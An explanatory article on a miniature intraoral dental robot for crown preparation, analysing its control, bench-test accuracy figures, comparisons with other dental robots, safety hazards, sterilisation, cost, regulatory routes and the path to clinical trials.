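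In November 2025, seven months before the announcement, the laboratory was still seeking students to work on two central parts of the robot, its control and its sensing. The University of Basel's *Control of a miniature intraoral robot and evaluation of its positioning accuracy* (2025) describes the first project. The second project was to compare sensing methods, then develop and test the best one (University of Basel, *Miniature sensing solution for intraoral device*, 2025).

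### A treatment from scan to crown

The University of Basel explains that the intraoral scan the dentist uses to plan the crown would also provide the shape of the splint. HotHardware reports that the splint is 3D-printed. It would have to grip the neighbouring teeth and leave the damaged one uncovered.

Someone then has to turn the planned shape into a path for the bur. The universities don't describe their software for this, but *Coverage Planning* describes a Tsinghua system that does a similar job. A technician designs the prepared tooth. The software finds the finish line on that design, sets up a coordinate system for the tooth and, on back teeth, separates the top surface from the sides. It then calculates the path. The MIR's software would also need to separate the top from the sides, because the robot cuts them with different burs. It would also have to allow for each bur's width,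 since the centre of a bur 1 millimetre wide must stay half a millimetre outside the planned wall.

At the treatment visit, the dentist would fit the splint and attach the robot. Jacobs describes two stages of cutting:

1. A wide bur works from above and lowers the top of the tooth.
2. A longer, thinner bur moves around the tooth and shapes the sides.

A wide bur clears a broad surface in fewer passes. On the sides of the tooth, the bur has to be long enough to reach the finish line and thin enough to pass between the teeth. Where two teeth touch and the plan removes 1 millimetre, a bur wider than that would cut into the neighbouring tooth, and one exactly 1 millimetre wide would leave no room for error.

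A thin bur bends more easily, however. A steel bur 1 millimetre thick and 8 millimetres long would bend by almost 0.02 millimetres for every newton of sideways force on its tip. Bending grows with the cube of the length, so a bur twice as long would bend eight times as much. A bur would usually bend away from the tooth and leave the wall slightly too thick, which can keep a premade crown from seating.

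HotHardware reports that the second bur gives the tooth its conical shape. An upright tapered bur could do this, and so could a straight bur if the robot can tilt it.

None of the descriptions includes an automatic tool changer, so a person would presumably change the bur between the two stages. The controller then needs the exact position of the new tip. If the bur's angle in its holder differs by only 1 degree from the angle set in the controller, a tip 15 millimetres away is 0.26 millimetres out of place. Jung told Dental Tribune that the team had not yet fully included the bur's exact position and angle in the robot's movement calculations.

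After the second stage, the dentist would remove the robot and splint, check the tooth and cement the crown. The researchers have not yet reported trying this whole sequence, even on a model.

### From the plan to the motors

Placing the motors outside the mouth saves space, keeps their weight off the splint, and keeps their heat away from the patient. Cables and tubes run to the robot alongside the flexible shafts, but Nyfeler and Jacobs don't explain what the tubes carry. In an ordinary dental drill, tubes supply cooling water and, in many models, the compressed air that turns the bur.

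The controller converts each planned position of the bur into motor turns. It first uses the mechanism's dimensions to calculate where every joint should be, a step called inverse kinematics. It then calculates how far each motor must turn to move the joints there.

For example, when the knee robot shifts half a millimetre right from the centre, each right-hand nut travels 0.32 millimetres, which takes 1.28 turns of its motor. The left-hand nuts travel further, and their motors make almost two turns.

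According to HotHardware, the MIR's motor encoders are about 30 centimetres from the robot. The encoders show whether a motor has turned far enough but not where the bur is, which is why ADA Morning Huddle describes the control as open-loop.

Engineers can correct the calculation for a constant error, such as one from an arm 0.05 millimetres longer than designed. Bending is harder to correct because it changes with the force on the bur, which depends on the material, the depth of cut and the sharpness of the bur. The controller could correct for bending only if it could predict these forces or measure the bur's position.

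### Moving with the patient's head

Because the MIR moves with the teeth, it doesn't need the cameras that the Tsinghua arm uses to locate the tooth. Nyfeler writes that patients could move their heads relatively freely during treatment. But the shafts connecting the robot to motors near the chair limit how far a patient could turn. A large movement would also bend the shafts, which could increase friction inside them or pull on the robot.

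In the planned treatment, the splint would set the robot's starting position, so a splint that sat 0.1 millimetres too far to one side would shift the whole preparation by the same amount. The SARP team checked for such errors by scanning the mouth again after attaching the robot. The universities do not describe a second scan for the MIR.

In the bench tests, the researchers placed the robot at the centre of each test piece by hand, so the tests didn't measure how well a splint would position it. Jung says the manual placement added to the error, and he expects a later version to use a special bite block for positioning.

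The splint also has to carry the cutting force to the neighbouring teeth, because when the bur pushes on the tooth with a few newtons, the tooth pushes back on the robot just as hard. A printed splint can flex, and living teeth move in their sockets by several hundredths of a millimetre under a force of 5 newtons. The bur could therefore push the damaged tooth one way and the teeth holding the robot the other way. The tests did not reproduce this movement of the teeth because the test pieces had no sockets.

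A patient's lower jaw can also move without the head turning. If the robot is on the lower teeth and the patient starts closing their mouth, the upper teeth could press on it. Swallowing would also bring the tongue against it. Fixing the robot to the teeth would keep it in place during these movements only if the splint were stiff enough to resist the extra force.

### What the robot does by itself

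In the planned treatment, the robot would cut the tooth automatically. The dentist would decide whether the tooth needs a crown, choose the material and approve the shape. Jung describes the robot as an assistant for repetitive, standardised tasks and says qualified dental staff must supervise it.

According to Nyfeler's article, the MIR removes an amount of tooth calculated beforehand, and in the bench tests it followed set paths. Nyfeler also calls the robot "remote-controlled", which probably refers to the motors and controller outside the mouth rather than to a dentist steering the bur from a distance.

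The universities' announcements don't mention machine learning. The Zurich clinic's web page on dental robotics lists miniature intraoral robots and "AI-Powered Diagnostics and Robotic Treatments" as separate areas of research. The cutting doesn't need machine learning, because ordinary geometry is enough to calculate a path around a known shape.

The prototype has no camera and no sensor on the bur, so it can't detect decay, an old filling or a cutting error and adapt to it. The supervising dentist would have to notice the problem and stop the robot, but the device is 43 millimetres long and 26 wide and would hide much of the tooth from view.

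## What the bench tests measured

Tomooka, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) described the prototype and its tests in *Miniature Intraoral Robot (MIR) for Minimally Invasive Tooth Preparation*. According to ADA Morning Huddle, the researchers tested how well the flexible shafts carry torque, ran the robot around circular paths with and without grinding, and compared the ground surfaces with the plan. They also measured the cutting force.

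Jacobs, writing for the University of Basel, reports a positional error of less than 0.2 millimetres and forces below 5 newtons. HotHardware reports an average positioning error below 0.18 millimetres, a maximum error of 0.47 millimetres and a figure of 0.087 for the consistency of the path. It names no source, but the numbers probably come from the research paper, because the average fits the university's figure and all three are more precise than anything in its announcement. Neither account gives the number of runs or test pieces. ADA Morning Huddle lists the experiments without numbers.

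The two accounts agree only if Jacobs's 0.2 millimetres is an average. Jacobs doesn't say that it is, so a reader could easily mistake it for an upper limit, but the largest error was more than twice that.

### Where the bur goes and what it leaves behind

The press has also treated two different measurements as one. ADA Morning Huddle reports that the researchers measured the positioning error, which covers only the tool's position when it is not grinding. The deviation of the finished surface from the plan also includes errors that occur while the bur is cutting.

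HotHardware links the 0.18 millimetre positioning error to trials on resin and ceramic, which makes it sound like the accuracy of a finished cut. The interviewer for Dental Tribune told Jung that the prototype had achieved "preparation accuracy in the micrometre range", but that could describe almost any error under a millimetre, since 0.18 millimetres is 180 micrometres. ADA Morning Huddle calls the surface deviations low, but neither it nor the other accounts give the figure, which matters more for a crown than the positioning error.

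### Torque through the shafts

ADA Morning Huddle describes the torque transmission as "delay-free" and "one-to-one" at different speed and frequency settings. One-to-one means that the shaft delivered as much torque at the robot's end as the motor put in. Heavy friction along the shaft would have reduced the torque delivered. The frequency is probably how often the motor changed direction. Changing direction is a demanding test because a springy shaft has to unwind and wind up again each time.

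This is a good result for the drive, but it concerns torque rather than angle. A shaft without friction passes on all of its torque however far it twists, so the far end could still lag behind the motor by some angle.

Even so, twisting of the shafts is unlikely to explain most of the positioning error. If the MIR's joints run on screws that advance 0.5 millimetres per turn, a shaft would have to twist by 130 degrees to put a joint 0.18 millimetres out of place. The knee robot's builders estimated that its shafts twisted by at most 20 degrees. Slack joints, bending parts and small errors in the dimensions the controller uses are more likely causes.

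A short delay would also do little harm at the speeds used for grinding. The fastest cutting speed in *Coverage Planning for Robotic Tooth Preparation in Densely Constrained Environments*, the Tsinghua study, was 1.4 millimetres per second. At that speed, a delay of 25 milliseconds leaves the bur 0.035 millimetres behind its planned position, mostly along the path, where the error hardly changes the shape of the wall.

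### Circles in free air

A circle is a simplified version of the route around a tooth. It also exposes slack in a mechanism, which is why machine-tool engineers use circular tests. On each lap, the side-to-side movement reverses at two points and the front-to-back movement at two others. After a reversal, a loose mechanism doesn't move in the new direction until the motor has taken up the slack.

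If the circle had a radius of 4 millimetres and the mechanism had 0.06 millimetres of slack, as the knee robot's seemed to, the bur would cut a straight line for about 10 degrees of the circle, leaving a flat spot 0.7 millimetres long. A controller with the wrong scale makes the circle too large or too small, or turns it into an ellipse if the scale is wrong in only one direction. A badly centred robot cuts a good circle in the wrong place. An average error doesn't distinguish between these faults, although an engineer would correct each of them differently.

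The MIR was less accurate than its predecessor, the knee robot. The average and maximum errors HotHardware reports for it are both about 2.6 times those that Eugster, Merlet and colleagues (2021) measured in the knee robot's path test. The comparison is loose, because the MIR is bigger and also moves up and down, and the knee robot paused at each checkpoint. The knee robot's maximum error of 0.176, which also appears in the University of Basel fact sheet, is easily confused with the MIR's average of 0.18.

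The "average absolute positioning errors" in ADA Morning Huddle could be averages of the straight-line distance between the tool and its target, or of the size of the error in each direction separately. In the second case, the tool could be further from its target than any one average suggests. For example, errors of 0.18 millimetres in each of three perpendicular directions would put it 0.31 millimetres away.

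The 0.087 millimetres that HotHardware reported is presumably the robot's repeatability, which engineers calculate in several ways. If the figure is a standard deviation, many runs would have strayed further than that from the mean position. If it follows ISO 9283, the standard for industrial robots, it is the average distance from the mean position plus three standard deviations, and a typical run would have strayed much less.

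On either reading, much of the error repeated itself from run to run. If 0.18 millimetres is treated as the typical error and 0.087 as the random part, the part that repeats is

√(0.18² − 0.087²) ≈ 0.16 mm

This estimate is rough, because the formula applies to RMS values and 0.18 is an average. But it suggests that better calibration could improve the robot a good deal before anyone fits a sensor.

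The controller may have been provisional too. In November 2025 the University of Basel was still looking for a student to define the control requirements, work out the robot's kinematics, develop a controller for accurate path following, and measure the accuracy against those requirements. The published errors may therefore be due as much to early software as to the mechanism.

### Grinding resin and ceramic

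The robot also followed circular paths while grinding. ADA Morning Huddle describes these runs as successful but mentions positioning errors only for the runs without grinding. Because the robot has no sensor near the bur, the ground test piece is the best record of where the bur went during grinding.

Researchers usually measure the cut by scanning the test piece and laying the scan over the plan, and the way they align the two can change the result a great deal. In the Tsinghua study, 90 per cent of the surface lay within 0.561 millimetres of the plan when the scan was aligned to the uncut teeth, and within 0.210 millimetres when it was aligned to the planned tooth. The switch removed 87 per cent of the squared error. A low deviation for the MIR would show that it cut in the right place only if the researchers had kept the scan in the test piece's original position, because software that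 slides the scan into the best fit can hide an error in position.

Software usually measures the distance from each point on the planned surface to the nearest point on the real one, which can make some errors look small. If a robot cuts a whole preparation 0.1 millimetres too low, the measured error is the full 0.1 millimetres on the top but only about 0.01 millimetres on a wall with a taper of 6 degrees, because moving a steep wall down hardly shifts it sideways. Since the walls make up much of the surface, the average error can be small even when the finish line is in the wrong place.

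Scans can also miss fine texture. *Coverage Planning* describes small steps on the prepared molar that were visible to the eye but not clear in the scan, probably because the scanner smoothed them out. The MIR moves a narrow bur around the tooth, so it could leave similar steps.

#### What the test materials can show

Cutting the soft, uniform resin of model teeth shows whether a robot can produce the planned shape, but it puts little load on the mechanism. Hybrid ceramic, a ceramic network filled with polymer, is a more demanding test. Jacobs describes it as similar in hardness to enamel, but the grinding forces could differ even if the two materials were equally hard. Enamel is almost entirely mineral and chips easily, whereas the polymer in hybrid ceramic helps stop cracks from spreading.

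A real preparation also cuts through enamel into dentine, the softer tissue underneath. Enamel is thickest near the biting surface and thins towards the root, so the bur may be cutting mostly enamel at the top of a wall and mostly dentine at the bottom. A robot that bends under load and can't detect the bending can cut the two tissues to different depths, an error that tests on a block of a single material don't reveal. For example, if the bur shifts by 0.01 millimetres per newton and the force falls from 4 newtons in enamel to 1 in dentine, the bur cuts 0.03 millimetres deeper in the dentine, even though the motors have followed the plan perfectly.

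Natural teeth also differ from one another. Yuan and colleagues used their laser robot on 15 extracted molars, planning the same depth and convergence angle for each. The resulting depths ranged from 2.031 to 2.147 millimetres and the angles from 6.3 to 7.8 degrees, and the differences between teeth were larger than chance would explain. The researchers expected accuracy to vary with the patient's age, the part of the tooth and any old fillings. A bur depends less on the tissue's composition than a laser does, so its results may vary less, but the MIR's tests on uniform materials can't show whether they do.

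ADA Morning Huddle mentions only circular paths, but a molar is closer to a rounded square, and its finish line rises and falls with the gum. To follow that line, the robot would have to coordinate its vertical movement with the other two all the way around the tooth.

### Less than five newtons

Jacobs compares the force limit of 5 newtons to the weight of a half-litre bottle of water, but doesn't specify whether the limit applies to both materials, or whether it covers the total force or only one direction. ADA Morning Huddle lists measuring the forces among the next steps, but the university release it was summarising describes the measurements as already under way and gives the result.

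Jacobs gives no figure for manual drilling either. In laboratory studies, dentists using high-speed drills have typically applied forces of around 1 to 2 newtons, so 5 newtons would be fairly high for a dentist. But the MIR's figure is an upper limit, and the robot may have pressed much more lightly for most of the cut.

A dentist keeps the pressure light and lets the bur advance as fast as it can cut, so the work slows down when the bur gets blunt. The MIR moves the bur along a set path, so a blunt bur or a hard spot makes the force rise unless its controller slows that movement. The 5-newton figure therefore applies only to the burs, speeds and depths of cut in these tests, and a slower or shallower cut would have needed less force.

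Accuracy depends on how far the force moves the bur. Keeping the bur within 0.05 millimetres of its path under a sideways load of 5 newtons would take a combined stiffness of 100 newtons per millimetre from the splint, robot and bur. Under that load, bending in a plain steel bur 1 millimetre thick and 8 millimetres long would alone move the tip by almost 0.09 millimetres. The tip would stay within 0.05 millimetres only up to a little under 3 newtons. The last pass around the walls therefore has to be much gentler than the limit Jacobs reports, which is possible if earlier passes have removed most of the material. The Tsinghua robot worked this way, making a rough cut before the accurate one.

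The universities' accounts give no cutting time or temperature for the MIR, and Jacobs writes that the team is still investigating its noise.

### Which errors a correction could remove

Jung told Dental Tribune that the prototype's accuracy was limited because the robot had no sensor to monitor the bur, its calculations did not fully account for the bur's exact position and angle, and it was centred by hand on each test piece.

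An error in the bur's position is the easiest to correct. As long as the same bur stays in its holder, the error shifts the whole cut sideways, up or down by the same amount. A technician could measure the tip's position once and enter it in the controller. The MIR uses one bur for the top of the tooth and another for the sides, so each needs its own measurement. If only one measurement is right, the top and sides will be out of line with each other, and moving the whole robot can't correct both.

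An error in the bur's angle is also constant, but sliding the bur sideways doesn't correct it. If the bur leans by 1 degree, one wall of the tooth gets a degree more taper and the opposite wall a degree less. The convergence angle, a common measure of quality, stays the same, so it wouldn't reveal the error. But the whole preparation leans, and on a wall 4 millimetres high the top is 0.07 millimetres out of line with the bottom. The robot could correct this only if it could tilt the bur in the right direction. Otherwise someone would have to reset the bur in its holder.

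Centring the robot by hand produces a different error on each test piece. If the robot sits 0.1 millimetres too far to the right on one piece and 0.1 too far to the left on the next, a correction based on the first would double the error on the second. Within a single piece the error is constant, so software can remove it from the measurements afterwards by sliding the scan into place. This helps researchers judge the mechanism, but it can't correct a patient's tooth that has already been cut.

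Averages can also understate poor centring. If a round preparation is shifted by 0.1 millimetres, one side is 0.1 millimetres too thick, the opposite side is 0.1 millimetres too thin, and two points between them are exactly right. The average error around the edge is 0.064 millimetres if all errors are counted as positive, and zero if positive and negative errors cancel out.

Because the sensor is missing, the controller can't detect errors that arise between the motors and the bur. Engineers could still correct some of these in advance. For example, a screw that turns slightly off-centre moves the bur the same way on every turn, so they could measure the pattern and store a correction. Slack and bending are harder to correct during grinding, because their effects depend on the force on the bur. A stored correction can't remove random scatter.

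### Beside other robots

The table lists the MIR's figures, as HotHardware reports them, alongside results from other machines. "With position" means the figure includes errors in both the location and the shape of the preparation.

| Robot | What it cut | What the figure describes | Result (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIR | Nothing | Positioning error, average and maximum | Below 0.18 and 0.47 |
| Basel knee robot | Nothing | Positioning error, average and maximum | 0.069 and 0.176 |
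| SARP (Ciriello and colleagues) | Six patients' teeth | RMS surface deviation, shape only and with position | 0.039 and 0.092 |
| Robot arm (Fang and colleagues) | 11 printed models | RMS surface deviation | 0.18 |
| Tsinghua arm (*Coverage Planning*) | One model molar | RMS surface deviation, shape only and with position | 0.117 and 0.321 |
| Peking laser (Yuan and colleagues) | 15 extracted molars | Average shape error, range across teeth | 0.05 to 0.17 |
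| Veneer arm (*In vitro evaluation of accuracy and precision of automated robotic tooth preparation*) | Ten model front teeth | Average surface deviation | 0.133 |

The MIR's 0.18 is an average for a tool moving freely, whereas the 0.18 for Fang's robot is an RMS value for finished surfaces, which includes errors from bending, vibration and locating the tooth. The matching figures therefore don't mean that the MIR cuts as accurately as Fang's robot.

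The MIR's surface deviation could be larger than its positioning error because grinding adds further errors. It could also be smaller, because only the part of a positioning error at right angles to the wall changes the wall's thickness, and aligning the scan with the plan would hide any constant shift.

Jung said the measurements indicate the system's potential but don't yet allow a direct comparison with manual work or other robots. Positioning error in free air has no useful equivalent for a dentist, who looks at the tooth and adjusts the cut along the way. A comparison with manual work would have to use the finished surfaces, with the dentist and the robot cutting the same material to the same plan.

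Figures from other studies can't establish whether the MIR is more accurate than a dentist working by hand. The clinician in the veneer study deviated from the design by 0.112 millimetres on average, while the guided preparations in Fang's study had an RMS deviation of 0.33 millimetres. The MIR's 0.18 looks worse than the first figure and much better than the second. But the studies differed in the tooth, the type of preparation and the way of averaging, and neither used the MIR's test pieces.

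### Would a premade crown fit?

A crown made in advance typically leaves about 0.05 millimetres for cement along the walls, and it may jam if the walls are too thick by more than that. To compare this with the MIR's positioning error, suppose that 0.18 millimetres is the average distance in the plane of the circle and that the errors point in random directions. The part at right angles to the wall then averages

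0.18 × 2 ÷ π ≈ 0.115 mm

This is more than twice the cement space. If the 0.18 millimetres already refers to each direction separately, the error at the wall is the full 0.18. In the worst case, with every wall too thick by 0.115 millimetres and a taper of 6 degrees, the crown would sit about 0.6 millimetres too high. A lift that large is unlikely because real errors would leave some places too thick and others too thin, but a few high spots are enough to keep a rigid crown from seating fully.

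The largest error, 0.47 millimetres, would be serious on a wall of the tooth, where it would mean either excess material that blocks the crown or a deep cut into the tooth. On top of the tooth, that much excess material could hold the crown several tenths of a millimetre too high.

Calibration would bring the robot closer to what a premade crown needs. If it removed all the repeating error and left only 0.087 millimetres of scatter, the same calculation gives 0.055 millimetres at the wall, about as much as the cement space allows. This figure is an average, so some places would still be too thick, and it excludes bending and any error in placing the splint.

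SARP is a practical benchmark because dentists permanently cemented five of its six premade crowns. SARP's developers set a 0.2-millimetre limit on error in shape and position together. The MIR's 0.18 millimetres would fall within that limit, but the limit applies to the finished tooth in a patient's mouth, and even SARP's worst result was lower, at 0.11 millimetres.

A more direct test, which Jacobs and Nyfeler don't describe, would be to make a crown from the digital plan, have the MIR grind a model tooth, and check whether the crown goes all the way down onto it.

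## What must change before the robot treats patients

The current prototype can't reliably cut to within the few hundredths of a millimetre that a premade crown needs, so the team plans to improve accuracy first. In June 2026 Jacobs and Nyfeler named position sensors and a camera as the next step. Jung gave Dental Tribune a longer list that adds a more stable mechanism, an exact bur position, a "smart bite block" for placing the robot, further software and a way to sterilise the device.

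### What sensors would add

The errors a sensor can detect depend on where it sits. A sensor on a joint lies beyond the flexible shaft, so it would detect a twist in the shaft but miss a bent bur or a splint that has slid on the teeth. Detecting a shifted splint requires observing the tooth itself, which the camera could do. But water spray, tooth dust and the bur would obstruct the camera's view, so it might get its best pictures between passes.

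The motor encoders would still be useful as a check. If they put a joint at 1.00 millimetres and the joint's own sensor reads 0.98, a twisted shaft can explain the difference. A reading of 0.80 would point to a slipped coupling, a broken part or a faulty sensor, and the controller should stop the bur.

Feedback can't restore tooth that the bur has already removed. If the controller takes 0.05 seconds to detect and correct an error, a bur heading into the wall at 1 millimetre per second cuts 0.05 millimetres too deep. A strong correction can overshoot because the motors act through about 30 centimetres of springy shaft, and the bur then swings back and forth, leaving waves in the wall. Cutting slightly shallow until a last, light pass would be safer.

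### Placing the bur and the robot

Jung told Dental Tribune that the next prototype will also define the bur's exact position within the device, but he didn't explain how. One way is to use a holder that always seats the bur at the same depth and angle. Another is to touch the tip against a reference point after each bur change, which would also reveal a wrong bur.

The smart bite block would replace centring by hand. Jung expects it to put the robot in the same place relative to the tooth every time. He doesn't say what makes it smart, or whether it would replace the splint Jacobs describes or work with it. In ordinary dentistry, a bite block props the patient's mouth open. If the robot's block did this too, it would stop the jaw from closing on the machine.

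Even if a block always seats in the same spot, someone still has to align the plan with the real tooth, as the SARP team did with a second scan. Consistent seating also matters within a single treatment if the dentist has to remove the robot to change the bur.

Jung lists software for treatment planning, robot control and integrating the robot into the clinical routine. The crown, the splint and the cutting path all come from one plan. If a dentist moves the finish line after ordering the crown, the crown won't fit the new cut, so the software has to track which versions belong together and reject a mismatched set.

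### Fitting it all into the same space

Jacobs says the team wants to add the sensors and camera without making the robot larger. Height is the tightest dimension. If mouth openings at the molars vary as they did in the implant study by Gargallo-Albiol and colleagues, each extra millimetre of height would exclude another 6 or 7 adults in every 100.

Making the robot stiffer may take less room than adding sensors. A pin only 19 per cent thicker is twice as stiff in bending, so small changes to the thinnest parts could help a lot. But Jung's phrase "mechanical stability" may also mean less slack in the joints, which thicker parts don't reduce. A spring holding each moving part against one side of its thread would take up the slack, but it would also add friction and make the shafts twist more.

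Sterilisation makes the problem harder. Dental practices usually clean saliva and blood off instruments, then sterilise them with steam, often at 134 degrees Celsius. Hinges, threads and coiled wire shafts have many crevices where saliva and blood can collect. The knee robot's builders glued its screws into the shafts because they had no room for a mechanical lock, and a dental version built that way would need glue that survives hundreds of steam cycles. Its sensors and camera lens would have to survive them too. The team could seal the robot in a disposable sleeve, which takes up space, or throw away the part in the mouth after each patient, which costs money. Jung mentions sterilisation protocols only as work still to do.

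### A power cut halfway round the tooth

If the power fails while the thin bur is shaping the side of a tooth, the bur stops spinning and the motors stop where they are. Many motor encoders count steps from when they are switched on and lose the count when the power fails. The published accounts don't specify whether the MIR's encoders are of this kind.

If the robot's encoders only count movement, the controller restarts after a power failure without the joints' positions. The usual remedy is homing, which means driving each joint to an end stop and counting from there. If the bur is resting against a tooth, that movement could gouge the tooth or snap the bur. Saving the last count before the power fails would help only if nothing moved afterwards, but a twisted shaft can turn its motor back a little as it relaxes. Some encoders keep the angle within one turn but lose the number of turns.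 On a screw that advances 0.5 millimetres per turn, each lost turn would put the joint off by half a millimetre.

Rauter, quoted by Jacobs, says that with sensor data the robot "would know where it is and where it needs to continue". If the sensors are on the joints, they must be absolute sensors, which give a position as soon as the power returns, before anything moves. The controller would then reverse its usual calculation and work out the tool's position from the joint positions. In the knee robot, for example, if the nuts were 5.36 millimetres apart on the right and 3.73 on the left, the controller could calculate that the body, if straight, was half a millimetre right of centre.

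After an interruption, joint readings can locate the bur's holder relative to the robot's base, but they can't show whether the patient has shifted the splint or how much of the path the bur had finished. A saved record could show the bur's progress, and a camera could check both the progress and the splint's position. It would be safest to restart by having the dentist check the splint and having the robot back the bur away from the tooth, bring it up to speed and repeat the last few millimetres of the path.

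If the power fails, the patient may also want the robot taken out before the power returns. If its joints are driven by self-locking screws, as the knee robot's probably were, nobody can push the bur clear by hand. The robot would need a manual release or a backup battery, and the universities' announcements describe neither.

### Hazards in the mouth

The table lists the main hazards and the safeguards described for each in the universities' announcements, Basel's student projects and Jung's interview. "Open" means that none of these sources describes a specific safeguard.

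| Hazard | Safeguard described for the MIR |
|---|---|
| The splint slips | Planned camera and position sensors, if they measure the tooth as well as the joints |
| The bur breaks | Open |
| The pulp overheats | A student project to find gentler cutting settings; no temperature limit or sensor |
| The bur touches the tongue or cheek | Open |
| The bur cuts the next tooth | The digital plan and the planned position feedback; no physical guard |
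| The patient needs to stop | Supervision by dental staff; no stop control or quick release |

A broken bur is hard for a robot to detect. The joints would still move correctly, so sensors on them would not detect the break while the stub passed over uncut tooth. A sudden drop in the torque needed to turn the bur might indicate it. The patient could also swallow or inhale the fragment. Dentists guard against this with strong suction and sometimes a rubber sheet stretched around the tooth, but the robot would take up much of the space that both need.

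Dental researchers often use a temperature rise of 5.5 degrees Celsius as the limit for heating a tooth's pulp. The limit comes from Zach and Cohen's 1965 experiments on monkeys, in which a rise of that size permanently damaged the pulp in 15 per cent of the teeth. A dentist can cut in short strokes and let water reach the tooth between them. The robot needs those pauses in its path, and it has to stop if a water tube gets blocked, because an anaesthetised patient wouldn't feel the tooth overheating.

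The fixture that held the Peking laser robot protected the neighbouring teeth, a feature that the 2021 review *Dental Robotics* also highlights. A splint with raised walls could similarly protect the tongue and cheek, but there is no room for a wall between two touching teeth. Dentists sometimes separate these with a thin steel band, which can withstand a brief touch of the bur but not steady grinding.

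A dentist using SARP could stop everything by lifting a foot from a pedal. The MIR will need an equally simple stop control, preferably with a button for the patient too. Stopping the bur is enough for someone in pain, but a patient who is choking or about to vomit needs the whole robot out of the mouth. A dentist can withdraw an ordinary drill in about a second, so the team should measure how long it takes to free the MIR from its splint.

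### The dentist's part

Jung told Dental Tribune that the robot is meant to give dentists more time for diagnosis, planning, talking to patients and making decisions, not to replace them. But someone has to watch while the robot cuts, and if that person is always the dentist, the robot frees little of the dentist's time. Jung says the supervision must come from "qualified dental personnel", which may include a trained assistant where the law allows it.

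A supervisor could catch a loose splint or a distressed patient, but the controller has to prevent errors just large enough to spoil the crown's fit, because they would be over before anyone reacted, even with a clear view. If the supervisor takes half a second to react, a bur moving at 1 millimetre per second travels half a millimetre in that time, ten times the usual cement space.

The dentist also has to be able to finish the tooth by hand if the robot fails. Dentists would get less practice at this if robots did most of the routine cutting, and a crown made for the robot's plan might not fit a tooth finished by hand.

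A machine can also assist without taking over the drill. *Dental Robotics* reports that a mechatronic system improved clinicians' positioning of the drill by 53 per cent in a bench test. Nobody had yet validated the system in patients when the review appeared. With such a system, the dentist can stop or change course at any moment but must still make the cut.

### Acceptance and cost

Press coverage has so far shown more curiosity about the robot than independent judgement of it. KOTA's *Would you trust a tiny dental robot?* (2026) praises the robot for moving with the patient's head, because even a small twitch feels huge with a drill near a tooth. It also argues that the robot must sense its position better before anyone should trust it near a real tooth, and that a mouth adds saliva, movement, nerves and anxiety. *Mini robot developed for crown preparation* describes dental robotics as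 still largely experimental in British clinics, although dentists abroad already use robots for implants. ADA Morning Huddle notes that its summary doesn't imply endorsement by the American Dental Association.

None of these articles quotes a dentist from outside the project. They also include no survey of patients, so Jung's expectation that seeing the finished crown first would raise patients' confidence remains untested for this robot. Patients might instead dislike having a machine fastened to their teeth. Noise could also bother them, and a microphone beside the robot may not record what they hear, because teeth and jawbone carry vibration to the inner ear.

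The universities haven't given a price. The cost per crown would depend heavily on how often a practice used the robot. If it cost 50,000 francs and lasted five years, a dentist making 100 crowns a year would pay 100 francs per crown for the machine, and one making 400 would pay 25. Splints, burs, repairs and sterilisation would cost extra. A busy practice might need a second robot to use while the first is in the steriliser. But the practice would save the cost of the temporary crown and perhaps a visit. In Switzerland the patient would probably pay the difference, since basic health insurance doesn't cover most crowns.

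### Approval in Switzerland, the EU and the United States

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts devices by increasing risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Powered dental handpieces generally belong to class IIa. A robot that moves the handpiece by itself would probably be in the same class, or in IIb if it delivers energy in a way that counts as potentially hazardous. For either class, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has designated to assess devices. The notified body examines the design records, the clinical evidence and the manufacturer's quality system. With the certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it.

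Swiss law follows the EU's rules closely and accepts the CE mark. Swissmedic, the national regulator, supervises devices on the market but doesn't approve them for sale. A trial of a device without a CE mark needs permission from both Swissmedic and an ethics committee. An agreement that let Swiss devices into the EU on equal terms lapsed in May 2021, so a Swiss manufacturer also needs an authorised representative in the EU to sell there.

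In the United States, the quickest common route is 510(k) clearance, for which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA used this route in 2016 to clear Yomi, a robotic arm that guides a dentist's hand during implant drilling. Yomi would be a poor comparison for the MIR because it serves a different purpose and the dentist holds the drill. A new kind of device with low to moderate risk can instead use the De Novo route, which creates a category that later devices can cite. If Perceptive's robot went through De Novo first, the MIR's manufacturer might then be able to use the 510(k) route.

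Regulators in all three places expect the manufacturer to list what could go wrong, reduce each risk and test that the fixes work. Electrical safety standards also require a medical device to stay safe when any single part fails, so the failure of a position sensor must not send the bur off course. In their announcements, the universities don't name a company that would manufacture the MIR and do this work.

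### From extracted teeth to a controlled trial

After resin and ceramic, the next tests would normally use extracted human teeth. They would show how well the robot cuts across the change from enamel to dentine, and could show whether premade crowns seat fully. A temperature probe inside the tooth could measure the heat from cutting. Meanwhile, volunteers could wear the robot without a bur to test how firmly the splint grips, whether the mouth has enough room for the device and how long it takes to remove.

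The first cuts in patients could be on teeth that a dentist is going to extract anyway, which limits the harm if something goes wrong and lets researchers examine the pulp afterwards. A small study like SARP's would follow, but researchers would learn little from it about rare accidents, even if every treatment went well. To be 95 per cent confident that serious harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 100 treatments, they would need about 300 treatments with none causing it.

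A controlled trial would then assign patients at random to the robot or to ordinary treatment. A useful outcome is the share of permanent crowns that fit at the planned visit without a remake. The trial would need about 140 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 95 and 85 per cent. Follow-up would have to last years to detect decay at the crown's edge.

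Neither Jacobs, Nyfeler nor Jung's interview gives a date for a first patient or mentions a planned trial. Nyfeler reports only that Rauter is confident the robot will pass its clinical test one day. SWI swissinfo.ch expects it will be some time before dental practices use the robot.

### Other uses the team has in mind

Jung described a long-term plan for a treatment platform that could also prepare implant sites, remove decay and open a tooth for root canal treatment. Preparing an implant site takes little more than drilling a straight hole, but the long drill has to fit between the jaws along with the robot. Opening a tooth for root canal treatment means cutting towards a target inside it, so planning the cut would require X-ray data as well as a surface scan.

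Removing decay would require the largest change to the present design. The MIR follows a path fixed in advance, but a dentist often finds the edge of the decay only while drilling, by its colour and softness. The robot would have to detect that edge as it cuts and adjust its path.
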